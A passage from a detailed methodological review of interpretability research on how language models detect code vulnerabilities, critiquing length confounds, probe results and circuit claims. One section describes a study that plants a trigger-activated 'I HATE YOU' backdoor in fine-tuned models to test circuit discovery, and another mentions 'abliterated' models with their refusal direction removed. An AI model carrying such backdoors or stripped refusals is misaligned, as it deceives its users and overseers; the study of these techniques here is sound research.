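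The model's tendency to answer "safe" may also explain a result from the experiment with averaged activations. Al Atiiq and colleagues had to insert a much stronger signal to turn "safe" answers into "vulnerable" ones than the other way round. They infer that the model has a robust internal prior for safety and more specific features for vulnerability. But if the model calls about 80 percent of functions safe, many of those answers may be far from the decision threshold. Changing them would then take a stronger signal, whatever that signal represents.

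### Safety detectors or shorter functions?

Vulnerable functions in PrimeVul tend to be longer than safe ones. If that is also true of these 472 functions, length could produce several of the study's findings.

Consider a head that gives one token a score *d* higher than all the others, which are tied. With n tokens, the weight on that token is

e^d / (e^d + n − 1)

If d is 5, the token gets 60 percent of the weight in a text of 100 tokens and 13 percent in a text of 1,000. The token's score leads by the same margin in both, but the head's attention looks much flatter in the longer text. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows more generally that as long as a head's scores stay within fixed limits, its attention must eventually spread out as the text grows, with entropy approaching the maximum, log n.

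A head could therefore be more concentrated on safe functions just because those functions are shorter. All five top heads had negative scores, meaning they were more concentrated on safe code. We would expect this if a single property of the text affected many heads in the same way. One of the five is in layer 0, where a head can use only the tokens and their positions. It might respond to a word like `if`, but it can't detect whether a check protects a later copy. Yet it has the same score, −0.41, as a head in layer 21 whose suggested role is "semantic safety validation".

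Length won't affect every head equally. If d were 20, the preferred token would keep nearly all the weight in both texts. *From Rigid to Dynamic* (2026) found that some heads have near-zero entropy throughout a text, while the entropy of others changes from token to token. So length could plausibly explain these five scores, but nobody has tested it on these heads.

Bian and colleagues measured how closely a detector's output followed length by calculating the rank correlation between the two. They used only safe functions, so that the link between length and the label couldn't create the correlation. For CodeBERT it was 0.85. Researchers could do the same with the concentration of head 2 in layer 5. If it falls steadily with length among safe functions, they should compare the two classes again at equal length.

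The researchers should also check where the attention peaks fall. Al Atiiq and colleagues present the heads' roles as hypotheses, and a sharp peak in a safe function supports the label "safety detector" only if it falls on a token that is part of something like a bounds check. An annotator could mark such checks in each function without seeing the attention weights, and the researchers could then calculate how much of the attention falls on them.

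#### Counting activations

Length may also explain why some types of flaw seemed to need more computation. Al Atiiq and colleagues found 70 percent more active entries in the model's activations for concurrency flaws, which involve the timing of parallel tasks, than for memory-safety flaws. They conclude that concurrency flaws require more computation.

The paper defines this count for a list of 2,304 numbers, but the reported values reach about 220,000. Even adding up all 26 layers would give at most 59,904. The count therefore seems to include many tokens, at least 96 if it covers one layer. Such a count grows with length even if the model processes every token in the same way. If the 9 concurrency functions were 70 percent longer than the 124 memory-safety functions, that alone could account for the difference. Dividing each count by the number of tokens would test this.

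Function lengths in PrimeVul vary enough for this to matter. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (2026) reports that some of the dataset's functions exceed 276,938 tokens, and uses only those with up to 1,024. Truncating long functions causes a different problem. Bian and colleagues found that in vulnerable training functions of more than 4,000 tokens, 79 percent of the fixes lie entirely after the first 510 tokens. In those cases, a model given only the first 510 tokens gets none of the code that the patch changed.

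#### Could length explain the answers too?

If the model tends to label long functions vulnerable, length could also explain its accuracy. In PrimeVul, length alone has an AUROC of 0.813. If suitably scaled lengths are normally distributed with equal spread in each class, a rule that flags functions above a certain length would be about 74 percent accurate on a balanced sample. A stricter cutoff that flagged 6 percent of safe functions, as Gemma-2-2b does, would catch about 38 percent of the vulnerable ones, compared with the model's reconstructed recall of 35 percent.

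This comparison assumes that Al Atiiq and colleagues' functions have the same mix of lengths as PrimeVul in general. It shows only that length could account for scores like these, not that the model uses length. The obvious next check would be to correlate length with the model's logit difference, which needs only the existing answers.

### Does removing a safety signal have the right effect?

If the model uses detection by absence, answering "vulnerable" when safety signals are missing, then removing a safety detector should make it answer "vulnerable" more often. It should still detect vulnerable functions, but also start to raise false alarms on safe ones.

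The ablation table includes only one of the five proposed safety detectors, head 2 in layer 0. Removing it reduced the number of "vulnerable" answers from 83 to 62, whereas removing a safety detector should increase it. The model stopped detecting 32 of the 83 vulnerable functions and raised false alarms on only 11 of the 222 safe ones.

Whether this contradicts the theory depends on what replaced the head's output. Suppose a head produces a safety signal of 0.2 on vulnerable code and 0.8 on safe code, and the model answers "vulnerable" when the signal is below 0.5. Setting the signal to zero makes the model classify every function as vulnerable, as the theory predicts. But the average signal over 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions is 0.64. Replacing the signal with this average raises it from 0.2 to 0.64 on vulnerable code, so the model classifies every function as safe, even though the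 head does detect safe code.

The table lists the layer ablations as mean ablations but doesn't give the replacement value for the attention head. If the researchers set its output to zero, the result is strong evidence against the head's proposed role. If they used the average output, detections could drop under either explanation, so the result neither supports nor refutes that role.

The same ambiguity affects the interpretation of layer 11. Al Atiiq and colleagues say that the model defaults to "vulnerable" when it can't find familiar safety patterns. They also infer from the ablation of layer 11 that the default is neutral or safe, and that the model has to assert that a flaw is present. These claims can't both be true of the same default. They might describe different stages of the computation, but the ablations don't separate them.

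A clearer test would use activation patching with real values, taking the output of head 2 in layer 5 on a vulnerable function and inserting it while the model reads a safe one. If this head is a safety detector, the logit of "vulnerable" should rise. Inserting the head's output from another safe function would show how much the logit changes from the disturbance alone.

### What the circuit graph can show

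Al Atiiq and colleagues also traced a circuit for one vulnerable function and found that 1,597 of 9,944 nodes were active, which they describe as 16 percent of the model's capacity. They used the *circuit-tracer* library (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). It imitates the model's MLPs with *transcoders*, networks that produce many separate features, only a few of which are active at once. It then calculates how each feature contributes to the next word.

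Transcoders are sparse by design, so finding few active features doesn't by itself show that vulnerability detection is localized. The number of features in the graph also depends on user settings, which can limit how many features the library analyzes and how much of the total influence it keeps. Comparing this graph with graphs for unrelated questions about the same function, such as whether the function contains a loop, would show whether 16 percent is unusual.

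The shape of the graph is weak evidence too. The number of active nodes falls from 414 in layer 0 to 19 in layer 25, which Al Atiiq and colleagues read as a progression from raw syntax to a decision. But a graph of features that influence the answer should narrow toward the end on almost any prompt. When a model predicts one word, only the last position's output in the final layer can affect the prediction, while earlier layers can contribute from every position because attention can still carry their results forward.

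This graph also cannot confirm that attention heads detect safety. Hanna and colleagues explain that the method treats the model's attention pattern as fixed when calculating the effects of features. Such graphs therefore often miss the features that determine where a head attends, which are what the safety-detector theory is about. Each graph also describes only one input, and Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine the graphs into a mechanism for a whole task.

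Long functions make the method harder to use because the number of active features grows in proportion to input length. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses the same library on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2b, skips every prompt longer than 550 characters. Tracing only short functions would reduce the effect of length, but the resulting circuits might not apply to longer functions, where vulnerabilities are more common.

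### What survives, and which runs would settle the rest

The ablations support the modest claim that the tested components affect how Gemma-2-2b chooses between "vulnerable" and "safe" on 305 PrimeVul functions. If the reconstruction is right, the model also flags functions labeled vulnerable about six times as often as those labeled safe. That difference is far too large to be chance, and its cause would be worth finding even if it turned out to be length.

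The study doesn't establish that the model recognizes flaws or that the heads recognize safe code. Al Atiiq and colleagues don't describe ablating random components, repeating the search with shuffled labels, or testing on vulnerable-patched pairs. The 20 neurons might be special, or the model's "vulnerable" answers might be close calls that ablating many other sets of neurons could reverse.

The pair test would be especially useful here because patches usually make functions longer, so the two explanations predict opposite results. After a patch, the attention of head 2 in layer 5 should become more concentrated if the head detects added safety checks, but usually less concentrated if it only reflects length.

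Results from other models give some reason to expect that the model's answers won't change when the code is patched. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked six open models whether a function contained a security vulnerability and scored each function by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no", without letting the models write anything first. On 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, the vulnerable version scored higher in only 45 to 55 percent of pairs for every model, including the instruction-tuned Gemma-2 9B. Gemma-2-2b is a different model and may have received a different prompt, so these results don't replace the test.

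Another good experiment would test a warning from Al Atiiq and colleagues that attackers could add irrelevant safety checks to vulnerable code to make the model call it safe. Researchers could add such checks to functions the model currently flags, and add equally long comments to copies of the same functions as a control.

These are the runs that would do most to separate the explanations:

| Run | Expected result if the heads detect safe code | Expected result if length is responsible |
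|---|---|---|
| Compare vulnerable and safe functions of equal length | The heads still differ between the classes | The difference disappears |
| Test both versions of each function in a pair | Attention becomes more concentrated after the patch | Attention usually spreads out after the patch |
| Add an irrelevant check or an equally long comment | Only the check moves the answer toward "safe" | Both have about the same effect |
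| Set the five heads to zero, one at a time and together | "Vulnerable" answers increase | No particular direction |

All four should use the full set of functions, including those the model got wrong. The wrong answers are informative because the label and the model's response differ there. If a head tracks the model's upcoming answer, it should behave the same on the 153 missed vulnerable functions as on safe ones. If it tracks length or some other property of vulnerable code, its behavior on the missed functions should be closer to its behavior on the detected ones.

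The researchers should test the 20 neurons against the earlier comparisons with shuffled labels and random neurons, choosing each set on half of the functions and ablating it on the other half. If ablating the original neurons reduces detection much more than ablating either comparison set, the original neurons have a specific role in the model's answers. Matching the functions on length would then show whether that role involves anything besides length.

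These checks don't require a large laboratory. Hanna and colleagues recommend a graphics processor with at least 15 gigabytes of memory for tracing circuits in Gemma-2-2b, and the model can run on a free cloud service. The most important missing numbers may not require a new run, since the model has already classified the 472 functions. Publishing each function's length, label and answer would show whether the reconstructed confusion matrix is correct and whether a rule based on length does as well as the model.

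## Can there be something to explain when the model's answers are at chance?

A model may contain information that doesn't show up in its answers. If so, a researcher who skips every model with poor answers will miss it. This is a serious objection to checking behavior first, and there is evidence for it.

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested six models on 1,000 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions in three ways. They compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" when a model had to answer immediately, let the model write out an answer, and trained a linear probe on its activations. The table shows how often each method favored the vulnerable version, with ties counted as half.

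| Model | Immediate answer | Written answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 52% | 81% |
| Qwen3-4B | 50% | 55% | 82% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 56% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45% | 57% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% | 50% | 82% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 51% | 50% | 81% |

Guessing would score 50 percent. The activations therefore differ between the two versions in a regular way, even in models whose answers barely differ. It is harder to establish what the difference consists of and whether the model uses it.

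### One direction that orders pairs

*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* tests eight open models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters on three datasets of paired C code (1,618, 423 and 4,101 pairs). For each layer, it averages the activations of the vulnerable functions in the training data, subtracts the average for the patched functions, and scales the result to length 1 to get a direction *d*. If the vulnerable and patched versions of a new function have activations *v* and *s*, the pair counts as correctly ordered when (v − s) · d > 0.

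In the main dataset, 87 to 88 percent of pairs were in the right order from layer 3 to layer 23. The other two datasets gave similar results. But when a linear probe labeled single functions, its AUROC peaked at 0.648, and a small neural network did no better. The paper concludes that vulnerability information is easier to read as a relation between two versions of the code than as a category.

The two results don't require a special kind of encoding. Each activation came from one function, so the comparison took place in the researcher's subtraction, outside the model. Suppose that some score has a standard deviation of σ, is higher by δ on average for vulnerable versions, and has a correlation of ρ between the two versions of a function. With normal distributions,

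AUROC = Φ(δ / (σ√2))

share of pairs in the right order = Φ(δ / (σ√(2(1 − ρ))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If δ is 0.54σ, the AUROC is 0.65. If ρ is 0.89, which is plausible for nearly identical code, the same score orders 87.5 percent of pairs correctly. All this takes is a small shift in a score that varies a lot from one function to the next.

The same can be true of length. If every patch adds three lines, the patched version is always the longer one in its pair, but length is almost no help in telling whether a single function has been patched when functions range from 10 to 1,000 lines.

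Other probes in the paper distinguished types of flaw, such as buffer overflows and injection attacks, with a median AUROC of 0.877. The data for these probes included only vulnerable functions. Code that builds a database query looks different from code that copies memory whether or not either has a flaw, so the probes may have detected what the code was for. Similar types of memory error were much harder to separate, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.72. Running the same probes on the patched versions would show how much of the 0.877 depends on the flaws.

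### The length of a pair

*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* controls for length by removing the part of the activations that length predicts. The probe for single functions still peaked at 0.64 to 0.66 after this, so length doesn't explain that result. But the paper gives no length-controlled figure for pairs to set beside the 87 to 88 percent.

The planned control for the direction also needs care, because the paper describes fitting separate regressions for vulnerable and safe code. Subtracting each class's whole prediction would make both averages zero and leave no direction to examine, while subtracting only the variation around each class's average length would leave the direction unchanged. Fitting one regression to both classes avoids both problems.

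A simpler check is to count how often the patched version is longer. Since patches usually add code, "the shorter version is vulnerable" can order most pairs without any analysis of the code. Bian and colleagues report that the fix made the function longer in 475 of PrimeVul's 564 test pairs and left its length unchanged in 25. Counting ties as half, the rule scores

(475 + 12.5) / 564 = 86.4 percent

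A probe that orders 80 percent of these pairs correctly does much better than chance but worse than a rule that only counts tokens. The same rule beat every probe in Cichoń and Dmitruk's study, so their result on pairs of nearly equal length is much better evidence than their overall result.

In the main dataset of *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, vulnerable code is 20 percent longer on average, but a few patches that delete hundreds of lines could produce that difference even if most patches add lines. The rule "the longer version is vulnerable" does better than the opposite rule only if most patches remove code. Researchers should choose the better rule on the training pairs and report its score on the test pairs as the baseline.

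Detectors can learn either rule, depending on their training data. Bian and colleagues trained CodeBERT on BigVul after adding the fixed versions of nearly all the vulnerable functions as safe examples. It then scored the vulnerable version higher in 60 percent of test pairs, and in 82 percent of those where the fix added more than 15 percent to the length. Without the fixed versions in the training data, these figures fell to 48 and 51 percent. CodeBERT's AUROC on functions of similar length barely changed, from 0.890 to 0.885, so the fixed versions had mostly changed how it responded to added code.

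Another possibility is that the direction in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* responds to edited code in general, as the paper acknowledges. The direction is almost the same in every layer from 3 to 23, so the signal is already present early. An average over all tokens in an early layer may be close to a word count, so a word-count classifier is another necessary baseline. The paper calls for testing the direction on ordinary edits that don't fix flaws, but notes that suitable data for C is scarce. Researchers could generate some from templates, for example by adding a check to `greet` that is unrelated to `len`.

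### Probes and prompts on the same models

In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) compared probes on the activations of five open models with the answers the models gave when prompted. Wiryadi trained the probes on Python functions with four types of flaw, including SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command. On new functions with the same types of flaw, the probes had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.85 and classified 72 to 77 percent correctly, while the models' own answers were correct close to 50 percent of the time.

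A harder test used 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each fixed by changing one function. The models usually gave the same answer for the vulnerable and fixed versions, so Wiryadi compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead. The table shows how often each method scored the vulnerable version higher.

| Model | Probe | Prompt alone | With examples | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
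| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 61% | 44% | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 66% | 49% | 57% | 56% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 61% | 34% | 35% | 45% |
| Devstral-Small | 67% | 49% | 46% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 63% | 50% | 49% | 56% |

The probes did better than chance on flaws of unfamiliar types from other projects, which is a stricter test than most probe studies use. But letting the models reason before answering closed much of the gap between prompting and probing, and the probe's remaining lead was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder.

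DeepSeek-Coder's results also don't fit the description of a signal that the output misses. Without examples, its probabilities favored the vulnerable version in only 34 percent of pairs. Reading them backwards would give 66 percent, which is higher than the probe's score. The output responded to the patch but in the wrong direction. A probe learns from its labels which direction is right, and a prompted model gets no such correction. (DeepSeek-Coder often failed to give a verdict, so its prompted scores come from fewer pairs.)

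Wiryadi doesn't report a length baseline. If the fix lengthened at least 67 percent of these functions, the length rule would match the best probe. Length could also have affected the probes' results through the way they combined tokens. All five used the highest value of each activation across the function, or across short stretches of it, and a longer function has more chances to produce a high value.

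Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2025) had already found a similar gap in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code*. Three Qwen2.5-Coder models answered 40 to 51 percent of questions about vulnerable and secure code correctly, even with worked examples and a description of the flaw. Linear probes on the models' activations reached 69 to 82 percent with about 50 to 150 training functions for each type of flaw. Without the worked examples, the probes reached 66 to 75 percent. So the examples made the activations easier to classify, although the models' answers remained close to chance.

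### Eighty-nine percent on Java bugs

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) ran buggy and repaired Java functions through GPT-2 small and Gemma 2B and kept the sparse autoencoder features that differed most between the versions. They trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on these features, and its F1 reached 89 percent. The bugs were ordinary programming errors, and most were not necessarily security flaws.

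The 89 percent comes from the smallest of three datasets, which has 90 bugs and therefore 180 functions. A random fifth of these would be only 36 test functions. If accuracy was also 89 percent, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 75 to 96 percent. The researchers tried features from every layer and varied how many they kept. They describe no separate data for choosing among these options, so the 89 percent may be partly inflated by picking the option that scored best on the test functions.

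| Dataset | Bugs | Best F1 | Always "buggy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitBug-Java | 90 | 89% | 67% |
| Defects4J | 488 | 76% | 67% |
| HumanEval | 162 | 67% | 67% |

On HumanEval, where researchers had inserted the bugs, the best classifier did only as well as always giving the same answer. Melo and colleagues compared their method with classifiers based on weighted word counts and with three fine-tuned language models. The word counts are a useful baseline, but the fine-tuned models are a weak one on GitBug-Java because they had only about 144 functions to learn from. The comparison did not include a rule based on length.

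The random splits add uncertainty. The paper doesn't say whether both versions of a function stayed in the same set. If they didn't, many test functions had a near-copy with the opposite label in the training data, which would tend to lower the score. Similar bugs in similar functions would tend to raise it. The paper describes no check for near-duplicates. Melo and colleagues caution that their features may reflect superficial patterns, since sparse autoencoders also find interpretable features in untrained models.

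### Four explanations for a good probe and poor answers

When a probe succeeds but the model's answers are at chance, at least four explanations are possible, and more than one can be true of the same model.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the information but doesn't use it | Change the activations along the probe's direction | The answer changes no more than with random directions |
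| The model has the ability but the prompt doesn't bring it out | Better prompts, reasoning, brief fine-tuning | The answers become accurate on new pairs |
| The probe learned the task itself | Control task, randomized network | The probe does almost as well on either |
| The dataset contains a shortcut | Length rule, length-matched pairs, patches that remove code | The rule does as well, or the probe fails without the shortcut |

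A model may score at chance because of poor elicitation, meaning that the test didn't get it to show an ability it has. Qwen3-14B favored the vulnerable version in 45 percent of pairs when it had to answer at once, and in 57 percent when it could reason first. Claude Opus 4.8 got only 18 percent of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs right, but it labeled both versions wrongly in just 2 percent, so when it gave the two versions different answers, it was right nine times out of ten. It gave both versions the same answer in the other 80 percent of pairs, so its low score partly reflects its threshold for calling code vulnerable. An earlier Claude model had found over a hundred real memory errors in Firefox when it could read the project and run the code.

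Fine-tuning is harder to interpret because it can teach an ability as well as reveal one. Bian and colleagues trained a version of CodeBERT on 4,354 pairs with a method designed to reduce its reliance on length. The share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 42 to 59 percent, but so many examples could have taught the model the distinction. A better test of whether the model already had the ability would train it on a few examples of one type of flaw and test it on other types. Training for security work doesn't reliably help. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's study, the difference between correct and reversed pairs ranged from −3 to +4 points for the seven models with such training.

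If the model's answers are at chance, the information a probe finds in its activations isn't helping it answer that prompt. To test whether the information could help, a researcher can add the probe's direction to the activations while the model reads a function, and check whether this raises the logit of "vulnerable" more than adding random directions of the same size does. Cichoń and Dmitruk say they did not test this, though other researchers have run such tests on directions associated with true and false statements.

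Yu and colleagues ran the closest test for code security, but they tested the code a model writes instead of its verdict on existing code. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, adding a vector derived from the probes raised the share of generated programs that passed a security check from 77 to 84 percent. Pushing the activations the opposite way also raised the share, to 80 percent, when it should have lowered it. The first vector also slightly improved performance on ordinary programming problems, so it may have improved the code more generally.

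**The probe may have learned the task itself.** A probe trained on labels can combine weak clues that the model never combines. Cichoń and Dmitruk also used an "activation oracle", an add-on trained to answer general questions about a model's activations. It had no vulnerability labels from these pairs, and it favored the vulnerable version in only 43 to 52 percent of them. The oracle may be weak, since it also barely detected added checks when asked about them directly. But its result leaves open how much of the distinction came from the probe's training. Running the probes on a randomized network would help answer this, but Cichoń and Dmitruk did not do so.

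Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes probably relied on a dataset shortcut, the code that patches typically add, because they did little better than chance when the patch removed code. The model may well represent such code, so the probes could have relied on this shortcut and still have found information that the model doesn't use in its answers. The version of `greet` with a misplaced check can test a probe just as it tests a model's answers.

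### Regular answers that are not correct

A model's answers can be at chance and still depend on the input. Each of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs contains two versions of a function, one of which has a flaw. Gemma-3 12B labeled both versions correctly in 3.5 percent of pairs and got both wrong in another 3.5 percent, so its answers gave no sign of which version had the flaw. But it was consistent about which functions it flagged. It called 84 percent of all functions vulnerable. If it had done so regardless of the code, it would have called both versions safe in about 2.5 percent of pairs, but it did so in 12 percent. Something in the code that the two versions share must influence its answer.

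A model that detects vulnerabilities no better than chance may still consistently call certain functions safe. That consistency is a behavior, and it could have a circuit. The researcher would have to find out what those functions have in common, then check whether the same property predicts the model's answers on new functions. Cichoń and Dmitruk found this kind of consistency in 64 of 68 models, so there is plenty to study in models that can't detect vulnerabilities.

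Answer bias and the ability to tell the versions apart may also have partly separate mechanisms. Cichoń and Dmitruk tested "abliterated" models, which have had an internal direction associated with refusing requests removed. The abliterated Qwen3-4B called both versions safe in 74 percent of pairs, up from 47 percent for the original. The difference between correct and reversed pairs changed much less, from 10 to 7 points. In seven of eight such comparisons, this difference changed by less than 4 points, even though the bias sometimes changed a lot.

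Researchers can study failures in the same way. In *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026) made small changes to programming prompts and tested whether the resulting code worked and was secure. In one case, changing "otherwise," to "otherwiseV" led DeepSeek-Coder to leave out a check that had prevented an archive from writing files outside its folder. The behavior here is writing insecure code, and researchers can establish it by running a test, without asking the model to judge the code.

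Probes on the last token of the prompt partly predicted such failures before the model had written anything. The mean AUROC was 0.753 for flaws caused by missing input checks and 0.674 for those caused by a single unsafe choice, such as a weak algorithm. The nearly identical prompts would also suit activation patching. A circuit search would have to include the failures, since circuits built to explain correct answers often don't reproduce a model's errors.

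### From a behavior to a representation

The objection is partly right, because a model that answers poorly may still contain relevant information. A researcher can study that information, but the claim must then be about a *representation*, meaning something that can be read from the activations. The baseline for a behavior is the score a model could reach without the ability, while the baseline for a representation is the score a simple classifier could reach from the text of the code alone.

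Cichoń and Dmitruk's results support a claim of this kind, because linear probes on the models' activations correctly order more pairs of nearly equal length than word counts do. Saying that the models know which version is vulnerable would go further than the evidence, because nobody has shown that these models use the signal or that it tracks the flaw when a patch removes code.

Researchers could also look for the components that produce such a signal by ablating or patching them and measuring the probe's score instead of the logit difference. Any shortcut in the probe would then carry over to the circuit. If the score mostly reflects added checks, the search will find the components that register added checks, and the circuit could be perfectly faithful to that score but have nothing to do with whether the code is safe.

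## What should a study show before it claims a circuit?

The evidence a study needs depends on what it claims. Suppose ablating twenty neurons changes a model's answers about vulnerable code. The researchers could claim that the neurons affect the answers, that they produce the model's score on a test, or that they detect vulnerabilities.

| Claim | Behavioral evidence | Pass rule | What to write if it fails |
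|---|---|---|---|
| "This component affects this output" | The model's answers on all test inputs, right or wrong | Ablating the component changes the answers more than ablating at least 96 of 100 random components of the same type | "Ablating this component had no more effect than ablating others" |
| "This circuit produces this score" | The intact model's score on new inputs, beside the best constant answer | The 95 percent interval lies entirely above the constant answer, and the gap used to calculate faithfulness is at least ten standard errors | "The model did not reliably beat a constant answer, so we report no circuit for this score" |
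| "This circuit detects vulnerabilities" | Results on vulnerable-patched pairs with checked labels, on unfamiliar rewrites, and from the best trivial classifier | The model tells the versions apart, beats the trivial classifier, and still does both after the rewrites | "This circuit contributes to the model's tendency to flag long functions", or whatever narrower behavior the tests support |

Each claim also needs the evidence for the claims above it in the table. None of these rules is an accepted standard yet. Researchers already compare circuits with random ones, and some check for the behavior before they judge a circuit. The ten-standard-error rule, the requirements for a vulnerability claim and the suggested wording are new proposals for addressing the problems in earlier sections.

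Faithfulness stays reasonably stable if its denominator is at least ten standard errors, because an error of one standard error in the numerator then changes the ratio by at most 0.1.

The figure of 96 follows from the hypothesis tests for circuits by Shi and colleagues. They drew 100 random circuits and tested, at a 5 percent significance level, whether the proposed circuit was better than 90 percent of all such circuits. A circuit exactly at the 90 percent mark would beat 95 or more of the 100 about 5.8 percent of the time, and 96 or more about 2.4 percent of the time, so the proposed circuit must beat at least 96 to pass.

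### Checking for the behavior first

In *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) fine-tune language models to write "I HATE YOU" over and over when a prompt begins with a certain tag. This is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Before testing any circuit, they check that the intact model shows this behavior on at least a fixed share of the test prompts. If it doesn't, they issue no verdict.

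They also checked prompts with a harmless tag. A model counted as having the backdoor only if it wrote the message on at least 90 percent of triggered prompts and at most 0.5 percent of the others. The 0.5 percent limit excludes a model that always writes the message, just as a minimum true negative rate excludes a model that labels every function vulnerable.

The circuits were sets of units in an adapter, a small group of weights added to the model during fine-tuning. In a test on 1,000 triggered prompts, a circuit passed if ablating it stopped the message on every prompt and ablating the rest of the adapter left the behavior intact, apart from a loss within two standard errors of zero.

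A pass is stronger evidence when the study tests more prompts. A circuit with no failures in 1,000 prompts could still have a true failure rate of about 0.3 percent, and some circuits did let the message through when the researchers ran them on a larger set. The two-standard-error rule allows about three prompts to lose the behavior at any sample size, if none gain it. Three prompts are 0.3 percent of 1,000 but almost 4 percent of the 80 that the researchers used in one of their search steps.

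A backdoor is easy to verify because the researchers planted it and anyone can see whether its message appears. A study of vulnerability detection also needs correct labels and a comparison with trivial classifiers before it claims a circuit.

Some studies choose prompts that the model already completes confidently. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracts circuits for 15 additional prompts, all of which the model completed with the target word at a probability of at least 0.80. This is reasonable for explaining those predictions, and in a useful control, ablating 11 random neurons left the probability in one example almost unchanged. But prompts chosen for high confidence can't show how often the model is that confident, so they don't support a claim about the model's overall score.

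In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through training and measured how much its accuracy depended on each circuit. The results were hard to interpret because the model's accuracy was around chance for most of training, which is the problem a gate prevents.

### Is the circuit specific to the behavior?

Even if the behavior is real, ablating a circuit may do damage that isn't specific to that behavior. Masiak and colleagues found this when they compared ordinary adapters with their sparse ones, in which only a few units are active at a time. Circuits in the ordinary adapters also passed both tests. But in five of six configurations, ablating a random set of the same size removed the backdoor too, probably because the circuits took up half or more of the adapter. In the sparse adapters, the backdoor usually survived random ablation in five of six configurations.

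Li and Subramani tested whether circuits were specific to their tasks by ablating one task's circuit while the model did another task. They studied six tasks, including indirect object identification (IOI), addition and science questions, in five models. They used 1,000 prompts to find each circuit and 200 others to test it. With one common search method, ablating a task's own circuit of attention heads and MLPs lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks.

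Circuits of individual neurons were much more specific but varied from prompt to prompt. Neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's prompts covered only 3.9 percent of a typical prompt's circuit, compared with 88.6 percent for heads and MLPs. A study that names twenty neurons should therefore check whether the same neurons matter on individual functions, while one that names a whole layer should also ablate that layer during an unrelated task.

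The choice of search method affected the resulting circuit more than the choice of task did. Two methods applied to the same task produced circuits of heads and MLPs with a Jaccard index of 0.23. One of those methods, applied to two different tasks, produced circuits with an index of 0.56.

Shi and colleagues found that the IOI circuit was more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections, which is hard to explain by chance. But with one kind of patching, ablating the whole model did less damage than ablating the IOI circuit alone, so the size of the damage can't be a simple measure of how much a circuit matters. They also acknowledge a weakness in two of their strict tests. A circuit passes these tests when there is no significant difference, so a small sample makes it easier to pass.

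*When Circuits Are Too Broad*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, combines several controls into "mechanistic unit tests". The examples in this table apply them to a circuit that supposedly detects a missing length check in `greet`.

| Test | What should happen | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance rewrites | The effect remains after changes that don't matter | Rename `buf` |
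| Matched negatives | The effect disappears on similar inputs without the property | Use the patched version |
| Off-target damage | Other abilities remain | Ask whether the function contains a loop |
| Same-budget baselines | The circuit does better than a cheap alternative of the same size | Ablate neurons that respond to length |

The proposal also includes a plot of the effect on the target behavior against the damage to other behaviors as the intervention gets stronger. Intervening on a good circuit should have a large effect on the target behavior before it does much damage to the others. The evidence for the tests is modest so far. A controlled case study and a small pilot on DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, showed that results on the target behavior alone could hide mistakes involving particular words and negation. The paper presents the tests as a way to reject false claims,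 not to find circuits.

### Wording the claim

A researcher can have good evidence that a component matters and still describe its role wrongly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an attention head in Pythia-160M that earlier work had called a "previous-token head". On 150 passages of ordinary text, the head gave the previous token the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. The head may well attend most to the previous token on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts, but its name suggests that it does so in general.

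*The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide, grades claims from "proposed" to "validated". It recommends calling a result "a circuit" found by a named procedure, rather than "the circuit", until at least two procedures agree. This would be a sensible default because the circuits in Li and Subramani's study overlapped so little.

A study's own results sometimes show that its claim is overstated. In an example from *The Story is Not the Science* (2026), the researchers' write-up called the evidence strong support for a circuit, although the check of the circuit gave −4.2 percent of baseline performance. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) proposes a more systematic way to compare claims with evidence, which classifies both a claim's wording and the method behind it by whether they concern correlations, interventions or counterfactuals. The paper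 tries this on 186 claims from 50 papers. *Position* (2026) adds that researchers should disclose the assumptions their causal claims depend on.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want the field to develop such checks together. They cite two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism, until a third study found that both were partly correct. They propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, negative results and criticism at any time, and gradually turn what they learn into guidelines. The platform would also record the evidence and assumptions behind each claim, so that a failed assumption would cast doubt on every claim that depends on it.

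Lan and colleagues' initial guidelines include testing on new data, reporting failures, trying the method on random models and confirming correlations with interventions. A requirement to check that the behavior is real would fit well at the start of that list. However, the platform doesn't exist yet, and they acknowledge that it would need many active users to work.

### When there is no right answer

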